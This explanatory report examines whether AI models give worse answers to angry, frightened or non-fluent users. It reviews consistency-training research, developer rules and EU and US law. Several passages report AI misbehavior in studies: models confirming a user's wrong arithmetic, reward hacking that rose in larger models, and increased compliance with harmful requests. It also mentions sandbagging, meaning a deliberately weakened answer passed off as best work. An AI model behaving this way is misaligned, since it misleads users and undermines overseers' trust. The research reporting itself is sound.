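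Sadrieh tested a method that compares every pair of wordings of a question, with no fixed version as a reference. It produced the best results of any method on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but did worse than training on a single wording on both Qwen models. On the two Llama models, outputs for different wordings became more alike on familiar tasks but not on new ones. He tuned the weight λ on only one small model, so better settings might have helped.

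*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method in which the model answers a question in every available wording. If more than half of the answers agree, training treats that answer as correct for all the wordings and pulls the less confident responses toward the confident ones. If there is no majority, training skips the question.

They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings lead to the same answer. With V wordings, of which n_c lead to answer c, this is

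agreement = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [V(V − 1)].

If seven of ten wordings lead to one answer and three to another, agreement is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 90, or 53%.

Across 11 datasets, the method raised the agreement of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 11.6 points and its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 8.9 points. Most of the benefit came from the majority vote. Training on the majority answer without also pushing the model toward confident responses raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4.

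The improvement also carried over to wordings left out of training. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations. Sadrieh's result was less encouraging, but his test was harder because his training data included none of the types of task in the test. Unlike Sadrieh, Hejabi and colleagues also started with a model that had already been post-trained.

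Gautam and colleagues used consistency training to reduce Gemma 3 27B's distress. They collected frustrated responses to repeated rejection, got answers to the same tasks without the rejections, and edited those answers to fit the conversation. Training the model to give the edited answers reduced its frustration to almost zero, even after 20 turns of rejection.

They also tried three methods that match the model's internal states, rather than its outputs, in the two situations. All three made the distress worse. The cause is unclear, but a long argument may share little text with the original request, leaving little internal activity to match.

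The success with outputs is surprising because the method is a form of imitation, which had failed when Soligo and colleagues tried it on the same model. The difference may be that Soligo and colleagues trained the model to imitate conversations that had been calm from the start, whereas Gautam and colleagues taught it what to write at points where it had become frustrated. If so, training for tone would work better with messages known to produce worse answers than with a general collection of rude ones.

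In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn high rewards. They grouped equivalent prompts, such as requests for advice on a master's degree from "a boy" and "a girl", and rewarded answers that were informative and equally so across the group. They report that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters then gave less variable recommendations about jobs and investments.

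Their measure of information is based on entropy, which reflects how varied or unpredictable a text is. Two answers with equal entropy can recommend entirely different colleges, or both be wrong. To train a model to answer equally well whatever the user's tone, the reward would have to depend on whether the facts in each answer are correct.

### Tones left out of training

People express anger and fear in more ways than a developer can list, so training a model on a few insults may teach it to ignore those insults and little else.

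The evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of training carry over to new situations. Gemma's calmness carried over from number puzzles to other subjects and to hostile rejections. The benefits of majority voting carried over to new wordings, but those wordings were all neutral templates for English classification tasks. Sadrieh's training data contained no typing errors, which he notes real users make. Even after the kinds of training he tested, a model's scores on the best and worst wordings differed by 34% to 57% of its average score.

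A developer could test whether this training generalizes by leaving some tones out of it. If a model trained on polite and rude messages also gave answers of more consistent quality under threats, flattery and panic, it would have learned something that applies beyond the tones in its training. The test messages should come from real users rather than from a model.

### Copying a wrong answer

A model trained to repeat the answer it gives to a neutral prompt will also repeat that answer's mistakes. If the training worked perfectly, accuracy in every tone would equal accuracy in the neutral tone. In Dobariya and Kumar's test, this would have raised ChatGPT-5-nano's score under threats by 11 points. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts, so the same training would have lowered its score under threats by 1.3 points.

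Majority voting has a similar weakness. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Hejabi and colleagues' Qwen model became more consistent, with agreement rising from 85.0% to 87.0%, but its answers got slightly worse, with F1 falling from 11.5 to 10.0. Majorities were unreliable on three of the 11 datasets, and the model was already weak on all three.

When people or software can check the answer to a question, the developer should train on the checked answer. This removes the problem for mathematics, code and much factual knowledge, but it is expensive for advice and long explanations because experts would have to review them.

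Sycophancy needs particular care. Africa and Mani deliberately gave models various faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They made some models sycophantic by training them on conversations in which the user's arithmetic was right and the model confirmed it. These models also confirmed wrong arithmetic, such as a claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

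Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani explain that the models were often sycophantic even in the answers used as targets, so the training reinforced it. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without post-training and barely changed in those that had already had it. The risk for a post-trained assistant therefore looks small, but Africa and Mani sensibly advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training.

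They also found that scores on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose after consistency training in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Those models had artificial faults, so an ordinary assistant might not change in the same way. A developer who trains a model to disregard hostility should still retest its safety, including on messages whose hostility reveals a plan to hurt someone.

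### Keeping the differences users want

A loss that compares whole texts will penalize any difference between two answers, including a sentence of reassurance for a frightened user.

Prabhune and colleagues distinguish core information, which should stay the same, from conversational style, which can vary. For example, a model should give the same answer about which repairs a warranty covers however a customer asks, while a tutor should adapt to what a student knows. Soligo and colleagues are unsure whether a model should express almost no emotion under hostile treatment, although their training pushed Gemma in that direction.

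Some developers may want to train the manner of answers directly. Shi and colleagues designed a policy under which the model is firm when the user has made a mistake or a doubtful claim, professional in refusals and on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law, and warm in response to emotional or personal messages. They chose to train this policy into the model because system prompts had unpredictable side effects. For example, an instruction to be warm lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy in mathematics but raised that of a Llama model.

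The categories overlap in the cases that matter most here. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed a button battery is asking a medical question in an emotional message. A purely professional answer may seem cold, and a warm one may take too long to reach the instructions. The model has to combine more than one manner of answering without changing the content.

Training examples could be built to do this:

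- An expert checks a neutral answer and lists the facts, limits and warnings that it must contain.
- A writer or a model produces a version of the answer suited to each tone.
- A reviewer confirms that every item on the list is still there.
- The developer trains the model to give each version in response to its matching tone.

The training set also needs pairs in which a change of tone should change the content, such as a question about a fatal dose with and without the user threatening their brother. Otherwise the model may learn that emotional language never matters.

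### What remains untested on leading models

The experiments varied and measured different things, and none measured how often models answered correctly when the user's tone was hostile or distressed.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, preference training | 27 billion | Repeated rejection, sometimes hostile | Expressed distress |
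| Gautam and colleagues, frustration experiment | 27 billion | Repeated neutral rejection | Expressed distress |
| Sadrieh | 8 billion | Neutral templates | Answer quality and variance |
| Hejabi and colleagues | 3 billion | Neutral templates | Agreement and F1 |
| Prabhune and colleagues | 1 billion | Wording and descriptions of the user | Variation in information |
| Africa and Mani | 70 billion | Several, including users' mistaken claims | Faults such as sycophancy |

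A training method that works on small models may not work on large ones. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training generally reduced reward hacking in models with up to 20 billion parameters, but increased it in those with 70 billion. They ran each of the larger tests only once, so the reversal is uncertain.

Developers may know more than they have published. Africa and Mani suspect that leading companies already see effects of tone in their own tests. They note that the makers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 all use a related technique, in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the best are kept for training. That technique doesn't compare answers to calm and angry versions of the same request, so it doesn't ensure the same quality across tones.

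A convincing experiment would give two copies of a leading model the same amount of extra training, one on requests in many tones and the other on neutral requests only. The second copy is essential because extra training alone changes a model. When Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own answers without any consistency method, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs.

The developer would then compare the two copies' accuracy in each tone, including tones absent from training, and count how many answers switched between right and wrong. Raters would judge whether the answers still suited a frightened or hurried user, without knowing which copy wrote them. If 5% of answers switched on a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about √(0.05 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. That is small enough to detect an improvement of half a percentage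 point, and the developer of a leading model could easily afford such a test.

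## What developers have promised and what the law requires

OpenAI says it aims to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. Anthropic and Google have published nothing as specific, and the main public tests of developers' rules don't compare answers to the same question asked in different tones. From December 2027, European law will require makers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks through design before they rely on providing information. It is largely unsettled how product liability and discrimination law apply to a chatbot that gives some users worse answers than others.

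### OpenAI's rule about phrasing

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI put the rule about phrasing under the heading "Don't be sycophantic" and illustrated it with examples of users giving their opinions. In one, a user asks about a definition of the electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad". In that example, the model is supposed to judge the definition on its merits. None of the examples under that heading involves an insult, a threat or a frightened user.

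The rule is also limited to facts. If a model gave a calm patient five correct warnings and a frightened patient only three of them, both answers would be accurate, but the frightened patient's would be worse because it left out two warnings.

Even so, the rule covers tone better than its heading suggests, because OpenAI gave it "user-level" authority. Guidelines on matters such as style can shift with hints in the conversation, but user-level rules give way only to explicit instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An angry message is not an instruction to be less accurate, so it may change the style of an answer but not the facts. A deployer can still override the rule explicitly, for example by telling the model to argue for one side.

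A second rule requires the model to uphold fairness by considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details. It has the highest authority, so neither deployers nor users can override it. In OpenAI's example, identical proofs by "Mike" and "Maria" must get the same score. The rule mentions demographic details and protected traits, but not tone or fluency. Halting English is usually irrelevant to a medical question and often hints at where the writer comes from, so giving a worse answer to a question written that way would at least go against the rule's purpose.

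For conversations about mental health, OpenAI asks for empathy but rules out unrealistic reassurance. Writing rules that combine comfort with honesty is difficult. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model look for pairs of equal authority that no answer could satisfy together. The researchers confirmed five of the 13 candidates it found. One concerned sycophantic reassurance, which frightened users are especially likely to invite. OpenAI responded positively and began discussing the five cases internally.

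OpenAI has revised the document several times since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false premises, but do not mention a change to the rule about phrasing. Because OpenAI announced a replacement on 29 October 2026, the 2025 wording is better evidence of what OpenAI was aiming for over the past year than of its exact rule today.

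### Why a model may not follow its rules

OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior it expects to reach within about three months. It gives four reasons why its models fall short:

- Training may lag behind a change to the rules.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that breaks them.
- No training process covers every situation that users create.
- A model may behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

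The last two reasons are also why training on some tones may not carry over to others.

Tone can also affect answers by design. In 2025, OpenAI began sending the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. After an update that October, it reported that its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, handled such messages as well as the reasoning models did, and it began sending some of them there instead. A distressed user could therefore get a different model from a calm user. This is reasonable if it improves the answer, but the release notes give no figures on whether medical or legal facts in those answers were as accurate.

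### What Anthropic and Google have published

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. It mostly explains values and the reasons for them, whereas the earlier version listed separate principles. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including answers and rankings of possible responses, so the document directly affects what later models learn.

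The constitution does not appear to contain a rule like OpenAI's about phrasing. Under it, Claude should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. That would cover a model that chose to punish a rude user with a worse answer, but a tone gap probably isn't deliberate. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's behavior "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but reserves them mainly for especially dangerous conduct. Its general approach may lead Claude to treat a frightened user well in situations nobody foresaw, but it gives outsiders no exact statement to check. Anthropic also warns readers of the gap between its intentions and its models' behavior.

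Google's nearest equivalent, *Our approach to the Gemini app*, is much shorter. It says Gemini should follow directions, adapt to users' needs and avoid passing judgment on their views. Google does not promise equally good answers however a request is phrased, and warns that "odd prompts may result in equally odd, inaccurate or even offensive responses". The warning is about strange questions, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a badly worded request deserves a bad answer.

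For its business products, Google Cloud warns more directly that quality may be inconsistent between users and that performance may be worse for varieties of English with less representation in the training data. It also discloses that all of its fairness evaluations are in American English. These disclosures are useful to a business choosing a model, but a customer of that business who writes in Nigerian English will probably never see them and could do little about the problem anyway.

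### What the public tests measure

In February 2025, OpenAI began publishing results on how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported significant improvement since May 2024, some of which may have come from changes to the rules.

In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reported a fuller test, which used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by how important or common each situation is.

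The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so it can show only roughly how a model handles any single clause. It also doesn't repeat the same request in different tones, so it can't detect when tone changes which answers pass but leaves the model's average score the same.

Outside researchers have run similar tests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked models against their developers' own rules, using each developer's model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The ranking is of little use today because the models are now old and Google's were judged against rules written in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow.

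Their study also shows that a good answer can break a rule. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, models were supposed to respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these failures to the wording of the rule.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, then puts models under pressure over several turns. This resembles a conversation with an angry user more than a single question does. But the pressure is meant to make the model break a rule, so the test measures resistance to manipulation, not whether a hostile user with an ordinary question gets a good answer.

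### System cards and "Tonal Resilience"

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. The 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 report knowledge tests in many languages, tests of social bias and measures of sycophancy. Neither breaks down accuracy by the user's tone, dialect or fluency in English. A test in well-written Spanish doesn't show how a model handles a Spanish speaker's halting English, and sycophancy tests usually vary what the user believes rather than how upset they are. Developers may run more tests than they publish, and newer cards may go further.

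The "Tonal Resilience" benchmark that Jagannathan and Mirchandani propose would fill this gap. The measures in their coding study suggest what it could include: correctness in each tone, along with changes in sycophancy and defensiveness. A simple score would be

resilience = A(worst tone) / A(neutral).

The 9.0% loss found with sarcasm would give a score of 0.91. A system card would also have to report accuracy and how many answers switched between right and wrong, as with any measure of consistency. The benchmark would be most informative if all developers used the same questions and an outside body kept some of the tones secret.

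### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for choosing job applicants, grading students, deciding who gets public benefits and triaging emergency patients. They also include AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. Classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends, so an ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it a medical question.

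The word "provider" covers more than the company that trains a model. A business that builds a triage service on a rented model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that service. A hospital that buys the service is a deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties, including documenting the model's capabilities and limits for businesses that build on it.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks and deal with them in this order:

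1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control the risks that remain.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The third step is directed at deployers, not users. A hospital's staff, for example, might learn that the system does worse with frightened patients and arrange for a nurse to check those conversations. The list does not include a notice asking patients to write calmly. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

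Article 15 adds that a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. It should be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from its interaction with people. An answer that becomes wrong because the user insulted the system or misspelled a word fits that description well. But Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" and does not mention tone. A provider could argue that a two-point gap is acceptable in a system that is more accurate than the alternatives.

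None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 4's duty to promote AI literacy is broader because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. As passed in 2024, it required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others operating AI on their behalf understood AI well enough. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to replace this with a duty on governments to encourage such training, and the 2026 amendment revised the article. Both the original duty and the Commission's proposal concern people who work for the company and don't oblige the public to learn how to write prompts, so a company can't use Article 4 to shift the burden onto its customers.

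### Product liability in Europe

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Manufacturers must pay even if they were not careless. The company that supplied a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside someone else's chatbot.

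Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. The directive's introduction counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as mistakes that people make with machinery through lack of concentration. Fear affects concentration too, and typing a confused message to a health chatbot is hardly misuse. The introduction also says that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

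The biggest uncertainty is whether bad advice counts as a defect in software or as wrong information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In the KRONE case, decided in 2021 under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had suffered a reaction. A chatbot company could rely on that case. An injured patient could reply that a newspaper prints the same text for everyone, whereas a chatbot produces its advice by processing the patient's message, and that the fault lies in the processing.

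### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design.

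The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label warning against doing so, and the tire exploded. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence that it could have used a safer design. By the same reasoning, a chatbot notice such as "Please phrase your question clearly" would be a weak defense for a company that could have trained the model to handle unclear questions.

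Not all courts follow this principle. Some still use an older version of the *Restatement*, which lets a seller assume that people will read and follow a warning. The injured person must also usually show that a better design was available. For a leading model, the small experiments on consistency training would be weak evidence that such a design was available. Evidence that the same developer's next model had no tone gap, at a similar cost, would be much stronger.

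As in Europe, US courts may treat a chatbot's words as information rather than a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable under product law for a mushroom guide that led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled before a final ruling. A tone gap, such as giving frightened people worse advice, looks more like a design fault than an idea, because nobody intends it to express a view.

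### Discrimination law

Most discrimination laws list the characteristics they protect, such as race, sex and disability. Rudeness, fear and haste are not on these lists, although severe anxiety may count as a disability. Limited English is closer to being protected because it is often linked to national origin.

Colorado came closest to a direct rule. Its AI law, as passed in 2024, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor people because of "limited proficiency in the English language". It covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and the like. Legislators later delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 wording may no longer be current.

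Older laws provide some protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied it to San Francisco schools that taught in English without helping students who spoke only Chinese. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), however, private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so they would struggle to sue over a model that unintentionally does worse with halting English.

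The American rule most relevant to a hospital chatbot is probably one the federal government issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients, including AI, and requires health providers that receive federal money to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. But part of the rule concerns tools that use national origin or another protected trait as an input, and a chatbot that reads free text has no field for such traits. Since 2025, the federal government has also opposed claims based on unequal effects, which makes enforcement less likely.

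California's Unruh Act prohibits businesses from discriminating by primary language, but it is not specific to AI and does not require them to offer services in other languages. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits discrimination by language, but the Charter mainly binds public bodies, and the EU's directive on racial equality does not list language separately. None of these laws prohibits discrimination against people for having little schooling, even though some models have given worse answers to users described that way.

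### A triage chatbot and frightened patients

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on another developer's model and sells it to a hospital. The chatbot tells patients whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to the emergency department. In a test, it recommends too little care in 10% of urgent cases when patients write calmly and 16% when the same patients write in fear. These figures are invented, but the six-point difference is similar to the rise in such mistakes that Gourabathina and colleagues measured after adding dramatic language to patients' messages.

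| Rule | Who has to act | What it would require | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | The triage company | Look for the gap and reduce it through design first | How small a gap must be to be acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 4 | The company and the hospital | At most, training for staff | How far the revised duty goes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The triage company and possibly the developer | Compensation for injuries caused by a defect | Whether bad advice is a software defect or only information |
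| US design-defect law | The triage company and possibly the developer | Compensation if a reasonable safer design existed | Whether the chatbot is a product, and what counts as a safer design |
| US discrimination law | Mainly the hospital | Equal access for people with limited English | Whether an accidental gap is unlawful |

In the EU, the AI Act sets the clearest duties. It lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so those duties would apply from December 2027. If the chatbot is also a medical device, the August 2028 date may apply too, though the EU is also revising its medical device rules. Emergency services exist to help frightened patients, so the company couldn't call their messages unforeseeable. It would have to consider a different model, further training or a tested rewriter before relying on a nurse to catch mistakes. A public hospital would also have to assess the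 chatbot's likely effect on patients' rights before using it.

Under the new directive, if a patient can show that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, a court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A breach of Article 9 or 15 of the Act could therefore help the patient win compensation. The company could still ask the court to reduce the award if the patient was also at fault, perhaps for leaving out a symptom. It isn't clear how much care a court would expect from a frightened patient with no medical training.

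Proving that tone caused a particular injury is harder. If every case that the chatbot gets wrong for a calm patient also goes wrong for a frightened one, the share of frightened patients' mistakes that are due to fear is

(16 − 10) / 16 = 37.5%.

A court that asks whether fear more likely than not caused the mistake would require a probability above 50%, which on these assumptions means an error rate above 20% for frightened patients. But a patient may not need to prove this, because it could be enough that the chatbot gave unsafe advice in an emergency, whatever the reason. Tone matters more if the company defends itself by citing the chatbot's good average accuracy, because the patient can answer that the chatbot has a known weakness that the average doesn't show.

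The patient's lawyers could also test this directly by having a doctor write a calm version of the original message with the same facts, then running both versions many times on the same model. If the model almost always advised going to the emergency department in response to the calm version but rarely did for the original, that would be far better evidence than an average over other patients. The lawyers would need the saved conversation, the system prompt and access to the version of the model that was running that day. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but a company can't disclose a model version it hasn't kept.

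## The arguments over who should carry the burden

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because the best arguments for giving the work to developers are about tone, while the best arguments for giving it to users are about missing information. Deployers can also do part of the work, especially when they know who their users are and which facts those users tend to leave out.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

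In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked how a society should distribute those costs. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, describes the goal as minimizing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Calabresi's best-known idea is the "cheapest cost avoider". The Federalist Society, an American legal organization, explains in a video that whoever can prevent a problem most cheaply should pay to prevent it.

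Applied to tone, the argument runs:

1. Whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it.
2. A developer can make a model answer equally well in every tone for less than users would spend on adjusting their messages.
3. Developers should therefore bear the losses that tone causes.

Making models robust to tone could plausibly take developers less work than it takes users to adjust their tone, since a developer trains a model once for everybody and users have to adjust message after message. But this is unproven. No published experiment has shown that training can make a leading model equally accurate in every tone, so nobody knows how much work that would take. The argument usually fails when a message leaves out facts the model needs, such as a child's age, which a parent can type in two words but training can't supply.

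The rule that one party should bear the loss is also open to dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economic analysis of accident law to point out that several parties can often reduce the same harm. If a rule spares one of them the loss, that party will invest too little in prevention. This table uses invented figures, in dollars per user per year, to illustrate the problem.

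| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User only | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Developer only | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 15 | 10 | 25 |

If only one party can act, it should be the developer, because the total cost is then $50 rather than the $65 it would be if only the user acted. But the total falls to $25 if the user also takes care, for example by including the relevant facts. A rule that puts the whole burden on one party can miss that saving.

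The objection that people take less care when they are spared the burden is stronger against sparing developers than against sparing users. Users suffer from bad answers, so they have a reason to take care whatever the rule. Few patients would leave out a symptom because a company might compensate them later. A developer that bears none of the loss has only its reputation and sales as reasons to take care.

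Coleman's deeper objection is that an accident may matter because someone wronged another person or violated their rights, which a sum of costs leaves out. Suppose 2,000 refugees could each pay a translator $50, for a total of $100,000, while training a model to understand their English would cost $1 million. Calabresi's cost rule would leave the expense with the refugees, although they can least afford it. Calabresi named fairness as a second standard, but Coleman finds it unclear whether fairness limits the pursuit of savings or is only one goal among several. For common tones such as anger and fear, cost and fairness probably both favor having the developer fix the model. They are more likely to conflict over dialects and languages with few speakers.

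### What a minute a day would cost

Following advice on phrasing takes users' time, which is easy to overlook because nobody bills for it. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) made this point about computer security. Herley valued an hour of an American's time at $14.50, twice the minimum wage, and calculated that one extra minute a day for 180 million people would cost $15.9 billion a year. He estimated that phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, cost Americans only $60 million a year. Following advice on spotting fake web addresses could therefore cost far more than the crime, and Herley concluded that users who ignored it were being rational.

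The same method gives an illustrative sum for tone. Suppose that ten million people each spend one extra minute a day rewording their messages. Together they spend

10,000,000 / 60 ≈ 167,000 hours a day.

At Herley's rate, that is worth about $2.4 million a day, or $880 million a year. Suppose also that training a model to answer equally well in every tone costs $20 million, an invented figure. If the training made the rewording unnecessary, it would pay for itself in just over eight days.

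The result depends mostly on how many people reword their messages because of tone. Most users write bluntly and probably don't spend a minute a day rewording. If only 100,000 people did, the saving would be about $24,000 a day, and the training would take more than two years to pay for itself. Developers usually replace a model sooner than that. With these figures, the training pays for itself within a year only if it saves at least 227,000 people a minute a day. This estimate leaves out the effect of wrong answers on people who don't reword, which could matter more than the time.

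Herley also provides a way to test whether advice is worth following. Suppose someone sends ten messages a day, all rude, to a model whose accuracy drops three percentage points when users are rude. That person gets 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 extra wrong answers a day. Spending a minute a day on better wording is worthwhile if each wrong answer wastes more than 3.3 minutes, which many would. For someone who sends as many messages but is rude in only 1% of them, each wrong answer would have to waste more than five and a half hours. Advice to be civil may therefore make sense for habitually rude users, but it would waste most other people's time if it made them check the tone of every message.

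### Losses that users can't see

Developers are better placed than users to find faults caused by tone, because they can send a message and a calmer version of it and compare the answers. A user sees only the answer to the message they sent, so they can't tell whether a calmer one would have got a better answer, and people can't protect themselves from losses they can't detect.

However, users can catch some errors themselves. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants often recognized inaccurate advice, but they were more likely to miss it when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. They also tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when it phrased its advice tentatively.

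Even a user who notices a wrong answer may not know its cause. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent nearly the same message and got opposite advice, and neither could have known whether another wording would have helped.

The evidence supports the claim that users can't tell when their tone makes a model less accurate, but that alone doesn't prove that developers must fix the problem. A developer could instead publish the model's accuracy for each tone, so that hospitals and other deployers could choose a better model. This would help individual users less, because a frightened person is unlikely to read test results before asking a question.

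### Users who can adapt least

Another argument for placing the burden on developers is that the people who lose most because of how they phrase prompts are those least able to change it, so it would be unfair to give them more work. Earlier experiments support this for people with limited English. The evidence is much weaker for tone alone, because many people who write rudely could easily write politely.

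Experience also seems to give some users an advantage. In *Learning curves* (2026), Anthropic compared newer users of Claude with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The long-standing users' conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often. The gap was about three points among people doing the same kind of task, and about four when Anthropic also adjusted for country, model and type of use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) presented skill with AI as a new class divide.

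That headline overstates the evidence. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. People who found it useless had probably stopped using it before six months, and early users may have been more skilled from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems with the comparison.

Anthropic also found in an earlier report that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's message. This could help some readers, since simpler language suits them. It would make the answers worse if they also left out a warning or a better option, but the finding doesn't show that they do.

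### Design that blames its users

Don Norman, a design researcher and former Apple vice president, objects to the habit of blaming accidents on human error. In *Human Error?*, he discusses a New York ferry that hit a pier in 2013, injuring 80 people. The captain had switched the controls to an unusual mode to deal with a vibration and later forgot. Forgetting was his mistake, but the controls made it easy, and Norman argues that clearer signals could have prevented the accident.

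Norman notes that people blame more than 90% of industrial accidents on human error. If the figure were 5%, he writes, we might believe it. Punishing the person leaves the design unchanged, so someone else makes the same mistake. In *Technology Forces Us To Do Things We're Bad At*, Norman (2017) adds that engineers tend to automate what they can and leave people to do the rest in whatever way the machine requires.

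Telling a frightened user to write calmly follows the same pattern. The developer knows that people panic, and panic makes the advice hard to follow. Platt (2011) draws a similar lesson from Herley's work on security in *Don't Get Me Started*. He blames experts when users ignore instructions that the experts should have known they would ignore.

A critic could reply that the comparison is unfair, because engineers chose the ferry's controls and nobody chose to make models sensitive to insults. This difference matters when deciding how much to blame the developer for the first failure, but it matters less once the developer has measured the problem, because releasing the next model with the same fault is then a choice. Norman's argument also has limits, since even a very well-designed assistant would fail to correct some user mistakes, such as asking about the wrong drug.

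### Why workarounds can prevent repairs

If users learn to work around a fault, the developer may have less reason to fix it. This argument assumes that workarounds hide faults from developers, and that developers respond mainly to faults they can see.

The best evidence for the first assumption comes from hospitals. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) examined how nurses handled everyday problems. According to a summary by Psych Safety, the study included 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and recorded 194 failures, mostly problems such as missing supplies or information. The summary calls the usual quick fix "first-order problem solving", in which a worker gets what the task needs and moves on. Hospitals couldn't learn from the problems that nobody reported. ECRI, a patient safety organization, cites a study by Edmondson in which 93%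 of nurses took the quick fix.

If a user deletes an insult, tries again and gets a good answer, the developer may count the conversation as a success. Users may also blame themselves instead of complaining. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behavior, found that many participants held companies responsible, while others blamed the model or the user.

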